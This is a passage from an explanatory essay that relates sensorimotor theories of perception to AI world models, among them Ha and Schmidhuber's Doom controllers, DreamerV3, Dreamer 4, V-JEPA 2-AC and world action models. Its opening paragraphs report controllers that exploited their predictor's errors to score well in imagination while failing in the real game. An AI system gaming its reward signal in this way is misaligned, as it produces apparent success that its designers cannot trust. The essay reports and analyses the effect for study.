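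Other controllers learned to exploit the predictor's errors. They moved in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from ever shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed, which no movement can do in Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that a controller trained to score highly tends to reach situations that the recordings didn't cover, where the predictor is wrong. Their controllers also had access to the predictor's internal memory, which made it easier to find movements that manipulated the predictor. These controllers had become attuned to lawful relations between movement and input that held in the predictor but not in the game.

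Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the imagined game less predictable. A setting called temperature, τ, controls how the predictor samples from the outcomes it considers possible. The usual formula raises each outcome's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If a monster has a 10% chance of shooting, this chance falls below one in a billion at τ = 0.1 and rises to about 13% at τ = 1.15. Controllers trained at different temperatures survived for the following average numbers of steps, out of a maximum of 2,100:

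| Temperature | In imagination | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers nearly always survived in imagination but did no better than random play in the actual game. Success in imagination is therefore poor evidence that a controller has learned anything about the world outside the model.

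Random recordings were enough for these simple tasks. For harder ones, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed a cycle in which the agent acts in the real game, the predictor learns from the new recordings, and the controller practises in the improved predictor before the agent acts again. They also suggested rewarding the agent for reaching places where the predictor makes large errors and so still has something to learn.

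### Dreamer and its own experience

Dreamer runs this kind of cycle continuously. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes its third version, DreamerV3, which consists of a world model, an actor that chooses actions, and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow from a situation. While the agent acts, all three learn from its stored past experience.

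The world model is a recurrent state-space model, which keeps a running memory h and describes each moment by a code z. If x is the sensory input, a the action and t the time step, the main equations are:

- hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁): the memory changes with the last code and the last action.
- zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ): the code describes the current input in the light of the memory.
- ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ): the model guesses the code from the memory alone.

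The sign ~ means that the model samples from a probability distribution. Other parts of the model use h and z to reconstruct the input and to predict the reward and whether the episode will continue. While the agent is playing, z comes from the second equation, which uses real input. An imagined rollout has no real input, so the model uses the guess from the third equation as z.

Training minimises

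L = L(prediction) + L(dynamics) + 0.1 × L(representation).

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the input and in predicting the reward and whether the episode continues. The other two terms measure how far the guess is from the code. The dynamics term moves the guess towards the code, and the representation term moves the code towards the guess, so that the codes become easier to predict. The representation term has a small weight because a code that contained no information would be the easiest to predict. As a further safeguard, training ignores the gap between guess and code once it falls below about 1.44 bits.

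To practise, Dreamer starts from a moment in its stored experience. The actor picks an action, the model guesses the next state and reward, and this repeats for 16 steps. Dreamer then works backwards through the rollout to calculate the return R at each step:

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁].

r is the predicted reward, v is the critic's estimate, and c is 0 if the episode has ended and 1 otherwise. λ sets how much weight the rest of the rollout gets relative to the critic's estimate. Since γ is 0.997, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 5% of its value, so the critic has to estimate nearly all the reward beyond the 16 imagined steps. The actor then becomes more likely to choose actions that led to a higher return than the critic's estimate. A small bonus for varied behaviour keeps it exploring.

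When Dreamer plays the real game, it samples each action from the actor without imagining any futures. It therefore only reacts under Laflaquière and colleagues' definition, which requires a perceiver to choose between movements by their predicted results. But Dreamer still uses its model in perception, because its code for the current frame depends on its memory, which in turn depends on its last action. This kind of use counts under the embodiment indicator for consciousness.

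DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and three-dimensional mazes, using the same settings for every task. In Minecraft, it had to find a diamond, which requires collecting 12 items in sequence, within episodes of up to 36,000 steps. Every DreamerV3 agent that Hafner and colleagues trained found one within 100 million steps, without learning from human recordings. The other algorithms they tested got no further than an iron pickaxe. However, the researchers made blocks easier to break, because a policy that samples its actions rarely holds a key down long enough to break them.

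Another experiment tested which of Dreamer's training signals mattered on 14 tasks. One version stopped reward and value predictions from shaping the model's internal states, and another stopped input reconstruction from shaping them. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction, so Dreamer's skill rests largely on learning what its input is like, whether or not anything in it earns a reward. This fits a theory that bases perception on regularities in sensory input. But both versions still received actions as input, so the experiment doesn't measure how much knowledge of the effects of movement contributed.

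Collecting its own data protects Dreamer in two ways. If the actor learns to exploit an error in the model, it will try the same actions in the real game, and their failure becomes training data. The actor also chooses actions using only the model's own state, so the data it collects are free of confounding. Like O'Regan and Noë's missile, DreamerV3 uses what it senses to steer toward a goal that someone else has set, but it learned the sensorimotor contingencies by steering, which the missile did not.

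### Learning Minecraft from recordings

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, took this protection away on purpose. They wanted to train agents for settings, such as robotics, where it is dangerous or slow to let a half-trained policy act. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors, with a record of every key press and mouse movement. Training had three stages:

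1. The model learned to predict video from past video and actions.
2. The same network learned to imitate the players on a given task and to predict rewards.
3. The policy improved by reinforcement learning in imagined rollouts, each of which started from a recorded moment. A penalty kept it from straying far from the imitated behaviour.

Two precautions reduce the risk of errors from learning from purposeful players. The part of the network that predicts the future isn't given the agent's task, so the task can affect predictions only through the actions. The predictor also learned only from an unselected sample of recordings, although the imitation stage used recordings selected for success. Hafner and colleagues used the unselected sample to avoid optimistic predictions. For example, a predictor trained on selected clips in which players always felled trees could learn that trees always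 fall.

Dreamer 4 was tested in 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. A policy built on Gemma 3, a model trained on images and text, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Before the test, Dreamer 4 had practiced inside its world model without acting in the real game. This practice improved on imitation alone, especially for harder items, and Dreamer 4 also reached the items sooner.

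The two results on finding diamonds aren't comparable, although DreamerV3's looks much better. DreamerV3 had a simpler set of actions and blocks that were easier to break, and its figure counts agents that ever found a diamond, rather than the share of episodes in which they found one. Comparing the results therefore can't show how much an agent gains from collecting its own experience.

To test Dreamer 4's predictor separately, people tried to complete 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or rowing a boat. They completed 14, compared with 5 in the larger version of Oasis. In Oasis, large structures that nobody had built appeared after a player placed a few blocks. Oasis had presumably learned that players who place a few blocks tend to place more, so it generated the extra blocks as if the player's actions had caused them to appear. Dreamer 4 largely avoids this error, but its memory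 covers only 9.6 seconds.

Passive video models lack action data, and Hafner and colleagues tested how much of it their predictor needs. They trained the predictor on all 2,541 hours of video but gave it the actions for only some of those hours. They then compared its predictions with real video, scaling the scores so that 0% matches a model given no actions and 100% matches a model given all of them. With 10 hours of actions, the predictor reached 53% on PSNR and 75% on structural similarity. With 100 hours, or 4% of the total, it reached 85% and 100%.

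What the predictor learned about actions also generalised to scenery it had seen only in video without actions. Minecraft has two further worlds that look very different from the main one, one full of lava and the other of black towers. A predictor that received actions only for the main world, and video without actions for the other two, scored 76% and 80% there on the two measures. A predictor trained only on the main world did poorly in the lava world, so video of the new places was necessary.

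These results suggest that a passive model of Minecraft already learns most of what is required to predict the effects of movement. It represents how the view changes when someone turns, and a few hours of labels are enough to link that change to the mouse. But the mouse and keys work the same way in all three worlds, so the test doesn't show that a predictor could transfer to a new body. The labelled and unlabelled recordings were also mixed in training, so the model didn't strictly learn about actions as a later step.

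### Adding a robot's actions to a model of internet video

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained an encoder, without action data, on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict a description of what was missing. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people operated remotely. The predictor takes the encoder's description of the current frame, the gripper's position and an action, and predicts the encoder's description of the next frame. An action is the change in the gripper's position, rotation and opening between frames.

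The robot's task comes as a picture of the desired result. If z is the description of the current frame, s the state of the gripper, z* the description of the goal picture and P the predictor, the system looks for the action a that minimises

E(a) = |P(a; s, z) − z*|,

the distance between the predicted result and the goal. It samples 800 possible actions, keeps the best, samples again around them, and repeats this ten times. The robot carries out the chosen action, takes a new picture and plans again. Each choice takes 16 seconds.

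Assran and colleagues tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They made ten attempts at each task in each laboratory and compared the system with Octo, a policy that imitates recorded actions without predicting their results.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
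| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

For the last two tasks, the system also needed pictures of intermediate steps, such as the cup in the gripper. Planning with Cosmos, a video generator that Assran and colleagues adapted to the same robot data, succeeded in 80% of reaching tasks but never in picking up an object and placing it. Cosmos took four minutes per action, even with a tenth as many samples.

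V-JEPA 2-AC comes closest so far to meeting Laflaquière and colleagues' definition of perceiving. It compares the predicted results of many movements, acts in a real room and then observes the room again. It made none of the movements it was trained on, and nearly all of its visual knowledge came from passive video. If one accepts that definition, V-JEPA 2-AC is strong evidence that an agent can learn to perceive late in its training and from other people's actions.

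V-JEPA 2-AC's main weakness concerns a very basic contingency, the link between a command such as "forward" and the direction the arm moves. The system has to infer this link from the picture, but the robot's base is often out of view, which leaves the direction ambiguous. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well. O'Regan and Noë's engineers would have solved the problem by pressing a button and watching what moved. V-JEPA 2-AC sees the result of every movement it makes, but it plans the next one from the latest frame alone, and its predictor does not change. So new pictures correct its estimate of where the gripper is, but not its mistaken expectations about what a command does.

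### World action models

In V-JEPA 2-AC, a search procedure does the choosing and the predictor only evaluates the options. A world action model produces both the movement and the prediction. Wang, Shi and colleagues, in *World Action Models*, a survey of the field, define it by contrast with two relatives. A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that maps an observation o and a written instruction l to an action:

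p(a | o, l).

The other relative is the action-conditioned predictor, p(o′ | o, a), where o′ is the next observation.

A world action model estimates the two together:

p(o′, a | o, l).

Joint models generate the future frames and the movement in a single network. Cascaded models first generate video of what should happen next, then use a second module to work out which movement would produce it. In symbols, a cascaded model computes

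p(a | o, l) = Σ p(future | o, l) × p(a | o, l, future),

with the sum running over possible futures.

The first factor contains no action. It is a passive video model that also takes an instruction as input, and it predicts what the scene would look like if a demonstrator carried out that instruction. V-JEPA 2-AC predicts the result of each candidate movement, whereas a cascaded model predicts the task being done and then selects a movement to match. A cascaded model can do this well even if it has learned little about the results of movements that no demonstrator would make. Its predictions therefore reflect the demonstrators' sensorimotor habitat more than the full sensorimotor environment.

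Imagining the future before each movement is slow. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), it usually takes between 0.3 and 1.2 seconds for each short sequence of movements, compared with 0.06 to 0.2 seconds for a vision-language-action model. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, asked whether the wait is worthwhile. They built four versions of one robot policy on the same video generator and tested them on more than 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot:

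| Version | Learned to predict video | Imagines the future before acting | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | Yes | No | 91.8% |
| Joint | Yes | Yes | 90.6% |
| Cascaded | Yes | Yes | 91.3% |
| No video training | No | No | 83.8% |

Learning to predict video raised the robot's success rate by eight percentage points, but predicting the future when choosing an action added nothing, so all the benefit in this test came from the effect of prediction on what the network learned. Laflaquière and colleagues distinguish perceiving from reacting by whether predictions guide the choice of action. In this test, using predictions that way did not change how well the robot did its tasks.

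However, the policies had practised all of these tasks. *iWAM* (2026) also finds that Fast-WAM matches a version that imagines the future before acting on familiar tasks, but falls well behind it on unseen tasks and in unseen environments. This is what one would expect if prediction at the time of choice helps mainly when the policy cannot rely on what it has practised. *iWAM* proposes a compromise in which a network learns to extract the useful part of the imagined future in one pass, without rendering it.

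*OpenWAM* reports that world action models do better than vision-language-action models in conditions like those of their training, but generalise less well to new ones. However, the two kinds of model also differ in how much pretraining they had and on what data, and *OpenWAM* adds that enough varied data can make up for either weakness. The comparison in *iWAM* better isolates the effect of imagining because its models are closely related.

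Success rates may also miss differences in how robots perform a task. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) finds that world action models often make more progress with the target object and disturb other objects less than vision-language-action models do. World action models also have more internal features that relate to what is about to happen. The study does not establish that these features cause the more careful behaviour.

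*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) presents DreamZero, a model that generates video and robot movement together. Once the robot has moved, real camera frames replace the imagined ones in the model's memory. Without this correction, errors could build up as the robot kept relying on imagined frames that no longer matched the real scene. Interactive video generators lack this correction.

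### Video generators as planning tools

An agent can also use a separate video generator to try out its plans. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) calls such a generator's predictions plausible if they look right, controllable if they respond correctly to the robot's actions, and actionable if they measurably improve the agent's decisions or learning. Most tests of generators, including tests of how well Genie 3 follows key presses, measure plausibility or controllability.

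*World-in-World* (2025) tests the third. It connects different generators to agents that predict, act and replan in four interactive environments. The main measure is whether the agents complete their tasks. Controllability mattered more than visual quality, which did not guarantee success. Further training on recordings of actions and their results helped more than switching to a better video generator. Agents also did substantially better when they could use more computation for prediction before acting.

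The finding about recordings fits the Dreamer 4 and V-JEPA 2-AC results. In both cases, the passive model had learned a great deal about how scenes look and change, and a modest amount of action data made that knowledge usable. *World-in-World* adds that more passive knowledge is a poor substitute for action data.

*WorldArena* (2026) finds the same division between types of model. Commercial video generators produce the best-looking video, while models built for robots do better on measures of interaction, such as whether objects follow the right path. A harder test is whether a generated video can be turned into movements that a robot can carry out. The Decoder's *World Action Models give robots the ability to simulate consequences* reports that many visually convincing models have success rates near zero on a test of this kind. A video of a hand lifting a cup can look right even if no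 sequence of joint movements would produce it.

### Models hidden in policies

Engineers built predictors into DreamerV3 and V-JEPA 2-AC. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, even if no one built a predictor into it, and that the model can be recovered from the agent's choices.

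The recovery resembles finding out what someone believes by offering them bets. Suppose a button opens a door 70% of the time. An agent that presses it ten times can aim for either at least seven openings or at most six. The first goal succeeds 65% of the time, so a competent agent chooses it. If the goals are instead at least eight openings or at most seven, the first succeeds only 38% of the time, and the agent should switch to the second. An observer can infer from this switching point that the agent's choices fit a probability of about 0.7. Repeating this for every action in every situation yields a complete action-conditioned model. The recovered model is more accurate if the agent is more competent or can handle longer goals.

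The theorem complicates the enactive claim that skilled perception needs no model. Buhrmann and colleagues' two-neuron agent is not a counterexample, because it can do only one thing, and a specialist can manage without a model. An agent with many goals needs one, since a policy that chooses well for all of them already contains the information about what each action does. An enactivist can reply that containing the information is different from consulting it. The theorem doesn't require the agent to have a separate predictor or to imagine anything, and an outsider may have to query the agent a great many times to extract the model.

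Although the theorem shows that a general agent must contain a predictor's knowledge, a predictor need not contain an agent. The original result concerns agents that can observe the full state of their surroundings, which a camera never shows. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents without a full view.

### Imagination, dreams and exploration

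All of these agents act on a game or a room outside their models, which an interactive video generator never does. They differ in where their experience came from and in how they use prediction:

| Agent | Whose actions it learned from | Use of prediction while acting |
|---|---|---|
| Take Cover controller | A random player's | Reads the predictor's memory |
| DreamerV3 | Its own | Reads the model's state |
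| Dreamer 4 | Human players' | Reads the model's state |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Robot operators' | Compares the predicted results of many movements |
| Cascaded world action model | Mostly demonstrators' | Imagines a future and finds a movement to match |

Only DreamerV3 learned from its own actions in the real environment. The Take Cover controller and Dreamer 4's policy also learned by trial and error, but in imagined rollouts, so they explored before their first real game only if acting in imagination counts as exploration.

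A policy in an imagined rollout tries a move, gets a result and adjusts, and it can discover sequences that nobody in the recordings performed. A chess player who works through a position in their head can likewise find something new while already knowing all the rules. But the imagined results contain no new information about the rules themselves, just as a panel that displayed only their own guesses would be useless to O'Regan and Noë's engineers. If the predictor wrongly makes fireballs vanish, further practice only makes the controller better at exploiting the mistake.

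Dreams raise a similar problem for the sensorimotor theory. A dreamer seems to see a scene while lying still with closed eyes, which critics take as evidence that brain activity is enough for visual experience. Noë answers that the theory can explain how dreaming differs from seeing. Dream scenes are unstable, and a page of writing may read differently when the dreamer looks at it again. Dreamers have no real page to look back at, so their brains would have to keep the words in place, which the page does for people who are awake.

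Imagined rollouts have the same weakness. Dreamer 4's memory covers 9.6 seconds, so when something has been out of view for longer than that, the model has to generate it again without the frames that showed it. In a real game of Minecraft, the policy can turn around and observe what is there.

O'Regan and Noë's answer about paralysis also extends to dreams, because dreamers have spent their waking lives moving and know how movement changes what they see. On this view, a dream can draw on this mastery but could not be its original source.

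DreamerV3 fits well with the view that mastery requires experience of one's own. Each imagined rollout lasts only 16 steps and starts from a situation the agent actually reached, and the agent keeps returning to the game, where it can test what it has practised. Dreamer 4 learns from recordings of other people's play and practises only in imagination, yet when it is then placed in the game, it makes a stone pickaxe in nine out of ten attempts. Anyone who holds that view must either deny that Dreamer 4's success is mastery or explain what the agent's own experience would have added.

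Learning from its own play would have let Dreamer 4 detect changes in the game. If an update to Minecraft made wood sink instead of float, DreamerV3 could learn this by continuing to play and train. Dreamer 4, as Hafner and colleagues trained it, would keep practising in a world model where wood floats until someone supplied new recordings. Pezzulo and colleagues argue for robots that acquire their world models autonomously, partly because a robot could then ground instructions like "be careful, it's fragile" in its own experience of handling cups.
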